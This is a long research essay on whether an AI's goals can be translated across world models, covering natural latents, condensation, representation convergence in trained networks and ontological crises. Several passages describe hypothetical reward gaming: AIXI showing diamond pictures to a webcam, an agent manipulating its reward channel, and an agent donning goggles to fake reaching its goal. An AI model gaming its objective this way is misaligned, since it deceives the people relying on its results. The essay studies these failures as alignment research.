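Human goals can fail the test too. A commenter on *Natural Latents* said that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. Whether a friend's affection is sincere may be an example. If so, a person's goals may also be harder to translate than the concepts they use to get around.

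### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not small differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million random bits, where X₁ is the input and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. Bob is almost sure that the output is noise, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel working. To within about a billionth of a bit, the entire message is a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is a natural latent for Bob. Their latents differ by a million bits, although about 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's view.

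The damage seems limited, because a little data would settle the disagreement. A single wrong bit would convince Alice that the channel was broken, and 60 correct bits in a row would give Bob odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it worked. Commenters on the post questioned whether this is a defect, since Alice and Bob do expect very different things, and a short scientific paper can rightly change how its readers conceive of a whole field. The post offers a partial fix, a different choice of latents under which Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message. The general version of this bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

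The problem still matters for very capable agents, because they will usually predict the world somewhat better than people do. The theorem doesn't establish that our concepts must correspond to some of an AI's own wherever its predictions are only a little better than ours. However, according to a reply in the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs still holds when the predictions agree only approximately.

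The theorem also doesn't limit how hard a translation is to compute. Bob might store the temperature in encrypted form. As long as each coded value stands for exactly one temperature, his latent mediates and Alice's is a function of it, but she couldn't compute that function without the key. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they say agents would still have to work hard to find out which words refer to which latents. They also give informal reasons to expect minds to represent natural latents more openly. A system with a bottleneck between its inputs and its predictions should tend towards the smallest mediator, and a system that has to cope with the loss of any one input should track what is redundant. These arguments about what training or evolution would favour are plausible but unproven.

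Finally, Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same parts. Suppose coins 1 and 2 always match, coins 3 and 4 always match, and the two pairs are independent. If X₁ is coins 1 and 3, and X₂ is coins 2 and 4, the natural latent contains two bits. If X₁ is coins 1 and 2, and X₂ is coins 3 and 4, it contains none. Someone has to choose the parts before the theorem applies, and that choice may already reflect their concepts.

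### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many latent variables at once. *Condensation* (Demski 2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches. A single tightly compressed notebook would work poorly, because the clerk would have to fetch all of it for every question. Separate notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics would both have to explain differential equations, so the clerk would fetch that explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both. A third notebook on differential equations, carrying the tags of both subjects, avoids this duplication.

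In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, the answers are "given variables", and entropy replaces the amount of text. The total entropy of the notebooks needed for any set of questions can't be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set. Eisenstat proved that if two libraries are perfect condensations of the same given variables, each notebook in one is completely determined by the notebooks in the other that have at least the same tags. He also proved a more complicated version for imperfect condensations.

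Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement in condensation. The natural latent goes in a notebook with every tag, and each question has its own notebook for the remaining detail. Their example of what condensation adds has 36 points in a plane, which fall into four clusters, with the clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones describes the full set with no waste, but is very inefficient for a question about the last few points alone. A model with separate latents for the centres of the groups, the centres of the clusters and their common shape does well on most subsets of the points, because even one point reveals a fair amount about its cluster's centre.

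Few realistic cases are this tidy. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for better examples and calls one of his own, in which each observation is the sum of rolls of biased dice, somewhat artificial. A picture of a tree is harder because, although one latent might describe the tree's position and overall shape and another a branch, an observer who sees no points near the branch will also be less sure of the overall shape. When concepts overlap in size like this, a one-to-one match may be too much to expect. Two models of a random walk that divide it at different times seem to match only loosely, with a few latents in one determining each latent in the other. Eisenstat wants to know whether something similar holds for a standard model of a magnet near its critical temperature, where regions of aligned atoms come in every size.

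Condensation can also represent the position of a single atom. If "Where is this atom?" is on the list of questions, the answer goes into a notebook with only that tag. Demski calls such notebooks "bottom" latents, and thinks that Wentworth's theory leaves them out. But any two libraries that can answer the question will agree about the atom only because the question was on both lists. If it isn't on Bob's list, he doesn't need the notebook. Demski (2026) observes in *Condensation and Relevance* that both theories try to show that agents who already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, must also share many abstract concepts. If an agent cares about one atom in a gas, the atom's position would have to be among the variables it shares with Bob at the outset, because nothing else they have in common would lead Bob to it.

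## What trained networks represent when their task is microscopic

Neural networks offer a partial test of these theories, because researchers can read every number inside them. Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a photograph or a set of atoms, into a list of numbers called its representation of the input. Two networks' lists usually differ in length, and the fifth number in one does not correspond to the fifth number in the other. Researchers therefore compare how the networks arrange many inputs, for example by checking whether both place the same inputs close together.

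### Pictures and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claimed that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its best-known evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, the test lists the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model, then measures the overlap between the two lists. More capable language models overlapped more with vision networks.

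The overlap was small, though. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) ran the test with the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, and an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten matched, against 0.1 by chance. When the neighbours came from a larger collection of 15 million pictures, the average fell to 0.08. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. In a large collection, a vision network can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

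Part of this drop comes from the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a bigger collection, so the test measures agreement on finer distinctions. If it uses the nearest 1% of the collection instead, the overlap hardly changes with size. Networks that learn from pictures and from text seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions help only up to about 100 to 250 words. A microscopic goal would depend on fine distinctions, where the agreement is weakest.

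Researchers still dispute whether agreement grows with ability. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models did not follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using detailed captions written carefully by people. Across 21 language models, agreement with vision had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge exam when measured with these captions, and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

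The choice of measure matters here too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they used scores from shuffled captions as a baseline. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may have removed a real trend, because it takes the best score over all pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend went in the same direction as before.

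The broad categories of visible objects appeared even though these language models were not trained to produce them. But the task was not microscopic, and shared data could explain much of the agreement, since people chose what to photograph and what to write about. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity between trained language models to shared data and architecture, partly because untrained ones were even more similar (0.864 against 0.612). That comparison is weak evidence, because it uses a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in wide networks. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues tested networks on images and spectra of galaxies, which are further from everyday life, and agreement again generally rose with network capacity. But galaxies are much larger than everyday objects, while microscopic goals concern things that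 are much smaller.

### Networks that learn from atoms

Machine-learning interatomic potentials, which chemists use to simulate molecules and materials, are a better test because their training objective is about as microscopic as any. They take the element and position of every atom and predict the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. More than half were interatomic potentials. Others read molecules as strings of text, proteins as sequences of amino acids, or ordinary language. The researchers sampled 50,000 structures from each of several databases, fed them to the models and recorded each model's last hidden layer. They used four measures:

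- whether two models agree on each structure's 25 nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity
- whether distances between all pairs of structures correspond across the models
- how many independent numbers it takes to describe a model's representations
- how well the nearest neighbours in one model predict closeness in the other, which can differ between the two directions

The more accurately a potential predicted the energies of materials, the more its representations resembled those of UMA Medium, the most accurate potential. Models that read text strings agreed with models that read atomic coordinates more than Huh and colleagues' language models had agreed with vision networks. However, an earlier conference abstract of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter*, covering 49 models, called this kind of agreement "modest". Only about five independent numbers were needed to describe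 how the representations varied across a database of small molecules, and about ten for a database of inorganic materials. These numbers may be low partly because of the databases, since the small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes.

Models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. UMA Medium was trained on the materials database that supplied the test structures, which gave a second reason for other models trained on that database to resemble it. Shared data can't fully explain the resemblance, because among models of a single family trained on the same data, the larger and more accurate ones were closer to UMA Medium. But the data could still determine what the models converged on. The energies in these databases come from approximate quantum-mechanical calculations, so two models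 can agree because both learned the same approximation.

The results changed when Edamadaka and colleagues tested the materials models on unfamiliar structures, using a database of molecules, many of them large and far from their stable shapes. Nearly all the models predicted badly, and their representations became almost interchangeable because they all left out much the same information. The representations now grouped by architecture instead of training data. Similar representations are therefore poor evidence that networks have captured real structure unless the networks also predict well. Accurate models can also have different representations. A potential called MACE-OFF was among the most accurate on small molecules, but its representations were only weakly similar to those of the other good models.

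Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, found much less agreement. They tried to reconstruct each of four potentials' representations of single atoms and their surroundings from another's. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is roughly the error from always guessing the average. The mean error was 0.66 with one linear formula for all atoms, which leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained, and 0.37 (about 14% unexplained) with a separate formula fitted to each neighbourhood of similar atoms. Errors were lower between versions of one architecture trained on different databases, at 0.31 and 0.12 respectively.

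Chorna and colleagues don't find this surprising. A potential could store the energy as one number, fill the rest of its representation with unrelated details of the structure, and still predict just as well. This is consistent with the theorem on natural latents, which guarantees a translation only for information that separate parts of the world share. The two studies also compared representations at different scales. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged each representation over all the atoms in a structure, which could hide differences between atoms, while Chorna and colleagues compared atoms one at a time. The coarser comparison shows more agreement, as with pictures and captions, though the studies also used different measures.

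Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, made the representations of seven potentials comparable by choosing a set of reference atoms, or anchors, and describing every other atom by its relation to them within each model. The raw representations were specific to each model, but the new descriptions had a consistent geometry. These potentials, too, were trained on overlapping sets of materials.

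This evidence is mostly about whether networks agree, and much less about whether they discover large-scale quantities. The energy describes a whole structure, but the networks are trained to predict it, so they don't have to discover it. The potentials don't need temperature, because the energy of a given arrangement of atoms doesn't depend on how hot the material is. People need temperature when they use a potential to simulate a material being heated.

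Proteins come closer to what the theory requires. Some protein models learn only to fill in missing amino acids in a sequence, yet models of sequences and models of three-dimensional structures agreed almost twice as strongly as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues connect this with evidence that sequence models pick up constraints on how proteins fold. A fold involves the whole chain, and the sequence models were not trained to predict it, but their training data contained traces of it because evolution tends to remove sequences that fail to fold.

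### Slow variables in molecular simulations

Some networks do extract large-scale variables from microscopic data. An accurate simulation of a molecule advances by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, but important changes of shape can take milliseconds, or 10¹² steps. Federici, Forré and colleagues, in *Latent Representation and Simulation of Markov Processes via Time-Lagged Information Bottleneck*, trained a network to compress the full state *x* into a smaller description *z* that is useful for predicting what happens a time τ later. Apart from approximations that make it computable, the training maximizes

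I(*z*ₜ ; *z*ₜ₋τ) − β · I(*x*ₜ ; *z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋τ)

where I is the information that two quantities carry about each other. The first term rewards descriptions that predict later descriptions. The second penalizes detail about the present state that the earlier description could not have predicted, and β sets the size of the penalty. In tests on an artificial system and on short protein chains, the method outperformed earlier ones designed to find slow variables.

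Federici and colleagues also proved that a description which keeps all the predictive information at lag τ can replace the full state when forecasting any property, at that lag or any longer one. If the description loses some of that information, it forecasts at least one property worse. This supports Wentworth's reply to Soto, because the result doesn't depend on the goal.

But this result depends on the lag τ, which the researchers chose. With a lag of one femtosecond, the position of nearly every atom would help to predict the next state, so training would favor keeping it. The network learned the slow variables because it was trained to make long-range forecasts. An agent with a microscopic goal would also learn them if it had to plan far ahead, as the diamond maximizer would, but an agent that corrected atoms from moment to moment might not.

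### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict well without forming the concepts that people would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers followed.

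Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when applied to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

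The comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's mass barely affects its own path, so the transformer could hardly infer that mass from coordinates, whereas the comparison model had it as an input. But the coordinates do reveal distance, so this doesn't explain why so many of the formulas omitted it. More importantly, the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Each planet therefore repeated a simple orbit, which a network could predict by continuing the curve without representing force. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

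The same study tested networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. A simpler task involved a walker on a line of five positions. The walker can't step left from the first position or right from the last, but the same moves are legal in all three middle positions. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike. This grouping is cruder than bisimulation, which would separate the middle positions because they are at different distances from the ends.

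These results favour Soto and Harwood's side of the argument, since the training task affected which distinctions the networks carried over to new tasks. They would also be expected if concepts come from having many different tasks, because each network had only one. Richens and colleagues' theorems about world models likewise apply only to agents that can pursue many goals. None of the tasks involved coarse-graining a large system. Planetary systems and game boards have few enough parts to list individually, so the experiments don't show what a network would do with 10²² molecules.

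### Whether thermodynamics already depends on the observer

A philosophical objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis would remain even if networks agreed perfectly. Thermodynamics doesn't follow from the mechanics of molecules alone, although physicists often present it that way, which makes temperature and entropy look like quantities that any sufficiently intelligent observer must find. Someone has to choose a coarse-graining before the entropy has a value. One also has to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (the Past Hypothesis), because the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time and the same reasoning would otherwise imply that entropy was higher in the past. Sharp phase transitions, such as boiling at an exact temperature, strictly exist only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles. The critics argue that if the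 standard example of reduction depends on such additions, nature doesn't determine which concepts an observer must use, and networks may agree only because people supplied their data.

Two of the three additions do little to make agents differ. All agents in our universe share the same past, and for a litre of gas the difference between 10²² particles and infinitely many is too small to notice. The third, the choice of coarse-graining, is a more serious problem. Imagine a box divided in two by a partition, with argon-36 on one side and argon-40 on the other, at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, the gases mix. An observer who can distinguish the isotopes assigns an entropy increase of about 5.8 joules per kelvin for each mole of gas (about 24 litres at room temperature), while one who can't sees no change and assigns no increase. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed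 a similar case with two imaginary kinds of argon.

The best reply is that the observers' choices don't change the facts about the gas. With a membrane that lets only one isotope through, the second observer could have obtained up to about 1,700 joules of work per mole from the mixing. The first observer, who has no such membrane, couldn't have obtained any, so each entropy correctly describes what that observer can do. Once an observer has settled on its instruments, what to forecast and how far ahead, the physics determines which summaries work.

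This reply replaces the claim that every possible observer must share a single list of concepts with a weaker one, that observers with similar instruments and tasks will find similar summaries. An agent with a microscopic goal might build much finer instruments than people have, and so acquire distinctions that people lack. It would still have uses for the coarser ones. For example, an observer that can separate the isotopes still needs to know the pressure, at least to keep the box from bursting.

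### The missing experiment

No experiment has tested an agent with a microscopic final goal acting in a rich world. The interatomic potentials and the orbit predictor don't act. Even for networks that predict the effects of actions, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored. The closest case may be the reinforcement-learning agent that arranges carbon monoxide molecules on copper, since its task concerns the positions of individual molecules. But its world isn't rich, since it consists only of a surface and a tip.

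A simple version of the experiment seems feasible. Researchers could simulate a box of particles with a piston and a heater, and train several agents in it. One agent's reward could depend on particle 3's position, another's on the number of bonds of some type, and a third's on an ordinary quantity such as the work it extracts. They could then check whether each agent represents the volume and temperature of the gas. As a control, they could train other networks to predict the same rewards without being able to act. If the earlier arguments are right, the agent rewarded based on particle 3's position should represent the volume when it controls the piston, while a network that only predicts rewards in a sealed, well-mixed box should represent neither volume nor temperature.

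## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent that keeps learning will sometimes replace its world model, and a goal defined in terms of the old model may then have no definite meaning. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not refer to them at all.

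Even if the agent can still identify atoms, the old definition may give wrong results. In classical physics, an object's temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms, but in quantum physics, atoms have kinetic energy even at absolute zero. The atoms in a diamond at room temperature have roughly the kinetic energy that the classical formula assigns to 800 kelvin (over 500 °C), and cooling the diamond hardly reduces that energy. An agent that still used the classical formula to decide when the diamond was cold enough would therefore never stop cooling it.

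An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility depends only on its sensor readings, because their form doesn't change when its beliefs about physics do. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and maximizes the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

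### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc proposes a method for an agent that has an old model of the world and a new one it considers more accurate. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. Actions change the state with known probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with known probabilities. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models. The utility function U assigns a number to every state in the old model but to none in the new one.

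The method looks for a map φ that gives the probability φ(*t* | *s*) that new state *s* corresponds to old state *t*. The utility of the new state is then an average:

U′(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) · U(*t*)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. φ should match states one to one when the models have identical structures, and nearly so when the structures are nearly identical. He therefore adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other (a looser relative of bisimulation). To simulate the new model, the agent translates a new state into old states with φ, applies the old model's rules for the chosen action, and translates the result back with ψ.

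A measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence then compares the simulated predictions with the model's own. If P is the model's own distribution and Q is the simulated one, the divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*i*) · ln(P(*i*) / Q(*i*))

It is zero when P and Q are the same. When P gives one outcome a probability of 1, it is −ln of the probability that Q gives that outcome. This is 0.69 if Q's probability is 1/2, and infinite if it is 0.

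Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new models' matrices of transition probabilities for action *x*, and let A₀ and A₁ be their matrices of sensor probabilities. Each column of a matrix is the distribution for one starting state, and the divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

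The terms with T measure errors about the next state, and the terms with A measure errors about the sensors. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

### Four places become five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

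De Blanc's program searched for the maps by hill-climbing: it started from random values and made small changes that improved the score until none did. This method can get stuck at a solution that is better only than its close neighbours, and the program found several of these. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and new places 2 and 4 to old places 2 and 3. It split the new middle place almost evenly, with 0.503 going to old place 2 and 0.496 to old place 3. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

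The even split follows from the scoring rule. If the new middle place counted entirely as old place 2, the old model would assign probability 1 to reaching the left end after one step left. In the new model that step reaches place 2, so the penalty would be infinite, provided that the left ends match exactly. Counting the middle as old place 3 would likewise make the penalty infinite for a step right. An even split minimizes the combined penalty, but the predictions are still poor. A step right from the middle always leads to new place 4, yet the simulation assigns this a probability of only 0.36.

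De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds well for the old corridor, where an inner place returns to itself about 85% of the time, but the new middle place does so only 28% of the time.

The goal carries over cleanly because the right end has its own sensor reading, so matching it to any other place would produce wrong predictions about what the agent sees. Many microscopic goals have no distinct sensor reading. Suppose an agent in the four-particle box wants particle 3 on the left, but its only gauge shows how many particles are there, and the particles all behave alike. Swapping the labels of particles 1 and 3 throughout φ and ψ leaves the score unchanged. Of the 24 ways to relabel four particles, 18 attach the goal to a particle other than 3. This can happen even if the new model is identical to the old one, because de Blanc's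 conditions require a one-to-one match but not the original labels. A goal that depended only on the number of particles on the left would be the same under all 24 relabelings.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. For 100 particles with two possible positions each, φ would need more than 10⁶⁰ entries. The method applies only to models with finitely many states, and he leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, or when the two models use time steps of different lengths. He is also unsure whether an agent should treat uncertainty about which model is right separately from uncertainty about the state of the world. A designer could instead write a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest.

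A more damaging problem is that the method can't distinguish success from a convincing fake, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the agent in the corridor learns about goggles that display a simulated corridor, which its old model didn't include. Matching each simulated place to the old place it imitates gets the best score, because it reproduces the old model's predictions perfectly. The agent could then achieve its translated goal by putting on the goggles and walking to the simulated right end.

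### An agent that can believe only in atoms

De Blanc's agent changes its ontology and has to work out what its goal now means. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started partly to explain problems in AI alignment, describes an agent that cannot change its ontology, and so never has a crisis, but fails anyway. The agent is a version of the diamond maximizer. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines its utility as the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This definition looks exact and avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values. The agent also has unlimited computing power, its computer is separate from the world it acts on, and there are no other agents like it. If it still doesn't make diamonds, the likely cause is how its goal connects to its world model.

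AIXI can't be given this goal directly. It considers all the programs that could turn its actions into predictions of its sensor readings, and relies on those that have predicted well. One of them might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. If the designers rewarded AIXI for webcam images of diamonds, it would put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

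AIXI-atomic is a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them in 1900. In each simulated universe, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to, so the agent can count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Arbital assumes that someone has patched the rules to fit the phenomena then known, and that the agent knows what a webcam in each universe would record. On every turn, the agent updates the probabilities of the universes and takes the action that it expects to lead to the most diamond.

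Now the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of the universes it can consider contains nuclei or quantum fields, but some contain computers. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. On this hypothesis, our diamonds are only patterns in the computer's memory and don't count, so the agent tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do, but the agent has no direct reason to make any diamonds in our universe.

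Letting the agent believe in quantum universes would not fix this by itself. If its utility function still recognized only type-6 objects, every quantum universe would have the same utility, *c*. With D as the amount of diamond, the expected utility of an action would be

EU(*a*) = P(quantum) · *c* + P(atomic) · E[D | *a*, atomic]

No action changes the quantum term, so the agent would base its decisions entirely on the atomic universes, even if it gave them a probability of one in a trillion. Arbital describes both versions of the agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

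Arbital suggests that people sometimes have a similar problem. Someone who learns that everything is made of atoms may feel there is no room left for love or free will, because the things they value do not appear in the new description.

### Rebinding and carbon-14

A person who wanted diamonds would respond more sensibly to learning nuclear physics. They would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would go on wanting the same stones. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's method is arguably a candidate, though only for very small worlds.

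Rebinding raises questions that the old goal left open. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds. An agent that had never heard of neutrons had no view on whether they matter, and once it knows all the physics, no further experiment will settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. In Arbital's comparison, people can agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about whether to care about it as they would about a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of parts of the brain takes a position on that question. In the same way, rebinding a utility function is partly a choice of values.

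Whether the goal counts only carbon-12 or all isotopes of carbon would affect what the diamond maximizer does. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom would score only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. About 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond would fail this test, so the agent would have a reason to separate isotopes. If all isotopes counted equally, the agent would still have a reason to avoid carbon-14, because half of any amount of it decays into nitrogen within 5,730 years, and each atom that decays leaves its four neighbours with one carbon neighbour too few.

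*Diamond maximizer* stipulates that a nucleus with six protons is carbon, however many neutrons it has. But designers can do this only for distinctions they know about, and in 1900 nobody knew about neutrons.

De Blanc's method would also classify carbon-14, matching it to whichever element in the old model led to better predictions, regardless of what anyone wanted. If the old model gives each element one atomic weight, carbon-14 weighs the same as nitrogen but bonds like carbon, so the match could depend on whether the agent had an instrument for weighing atoms. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related question about where any automatic translation between ontologies would get its information about values.

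### Which microscopic goals are most exposed to new physics

Pärnpuu's 2016 master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, ranks changes of ontology by difficulty. In the easiest, a "bridge law" identifies something in the old theory with something in the new one, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. Changes are harder when many different arrangements can realize the same thing, as different brain states may all be pain. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu considers the replacement of one universal theory by another the hardest, as when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's and changed what "mass" meant.

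The goal of having particle 3 on the left is very vulnerable to a change in the agent's physics, because quantum mechanics does away with labels like "particle 3" and so no bridge law exists for it. Pärnpuu calls such goals warrantless, and gives the example of someone who tries to find their sister and then learns that they have no sister. The agent could adopt a substitute, such as having any particle of that type on the left, but this is a different goal and much easier to achieve. A goal about a nitrogen atom at a particular site in a diamond would survive better, because the agent can identify the atom by its element and position.

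A patternless table of scores is at least as vulnerable to this kind of change. If each of the four particles turns out to have three possible positions instead of two, there are 81 microstates, and the table has scores for only 16. The agent can't infer the missing scores from those 16. A map like φ could fill the gaps with averages, but averaging removes the variation that made up the goal. The agent would also have no way to recognize a bad translation, since any set of scores looks as reasonable as any other.

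The diamond maximizer's goal is more robust because nuclear physics provides a bridge law for carbon. The remaining difficulties are borderline cases, such as isotopes and atoms whose bonds are forming or breaking. An agent could weigh an ordinary diamond before and after learning about neutrons and get nearly the same number of four-bonded atoms.

Goals about quantities of a whole system can be safer still, depending on how those quantities are defined. The temperature regulator has trouble when it adopts quantum physics because its designers defined temperature by the motion of atoms. If they had defined it by which way heat flows when two objects touch, the agent could have kept its goal and its thermometer. People measured temperature long before they had good evidence for atoms. Similarly, quantum physics changed how physicists count microstates, but not how engineers calculate the entropy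 of steam from measurements of heat and temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents partly supports this ranking, since it guarantees a translation for the temperature of a gas but not for the position of one atom in it. But the theorem requires both theories to make the same predictions, and agents usually adopt new theories because they make different ones. The theorem therefore applies only where the old theory was already accurate.

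Even a large-scale concept can disappear when theories change. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. An agent whose goal was to store as much caloric as possible would have lost its goal when physicists abandoned the theory, even though its thermometers and furnaces worked as before. A goal is protected if it is connected to something that the agent can keep measuring and that each new theory has to explain.

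Pärnpuu's hardest case may also be less serious in practice than it looks, unless the agent is a maximizer. For a gold bar travelling as fast as an airliner, Newtonian mass and the relativistic mass that increases with speed differ by less than one part in a trillion, so an owner who just wanted to keep the bar would notice nothing. A maximizer searches for the cases where two definitions differ most. If its goal of maximizing the mass of gold came to refer to relativistic mass, it could raise its score by accelerating the gold it already had.

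A partly corrupted goal may be more dangerous than one that fails completely. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 classification by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the greatest danger comes from a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the utility function. Observers would find this hard to detect. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the utility function becomes so scrambled that the AI can't influence what it measures.

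### Representations change before physics does

Real agents would run into these problems long before they discovered new physics. As Arbital notes, an agent with limited computing power would not model most things atom by atom. It would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when designing one and in terms of atoms when doing chemistry. As it learned, it would find more efficient ways to represent the same things.

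The diamond maximizer might begin with a list of stones and their weights. After building a few thousand presses, it might drop the list and record only each press's output. Its beliefs about what diamonds are would not have changed, but a utility function that added up the weights on the list would now return zero. The agent that switched from tracking rows to tracking columns when its memory grew also changed its representation without learning any new physics.

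Revising the large-scale quantities that an agent uses for planning affects all microscopic goals, including those that new physics would not change. A goal about a pattern of atoms has to be linked to those quantities, and the agent revises them all the time. The link can also fail to carry over between two systems trained for the same job, as with the interatomic potentials whose representations of atoms could be translated into one another only roughly.

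### Whether the problem comes from writing goals by hand

In the comments on *Ontology identification problem*, a critic who is probably Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and specify which part of it is diamond. The critic considers this an obvious dead end for real systems, and almost as obvious a dead end for diamonds. An agent could instead learn what a word refers to from its perceptions. If its physical theory changed, it could relearn the word "programmer" by the same process it first used to learn it. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics.

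Six months later, the critic adds that Bostrom had independently responded the same way. When pressed, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work began, tended to fall back on a subtler justification that the critic had not seen in print. The critic does accept that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

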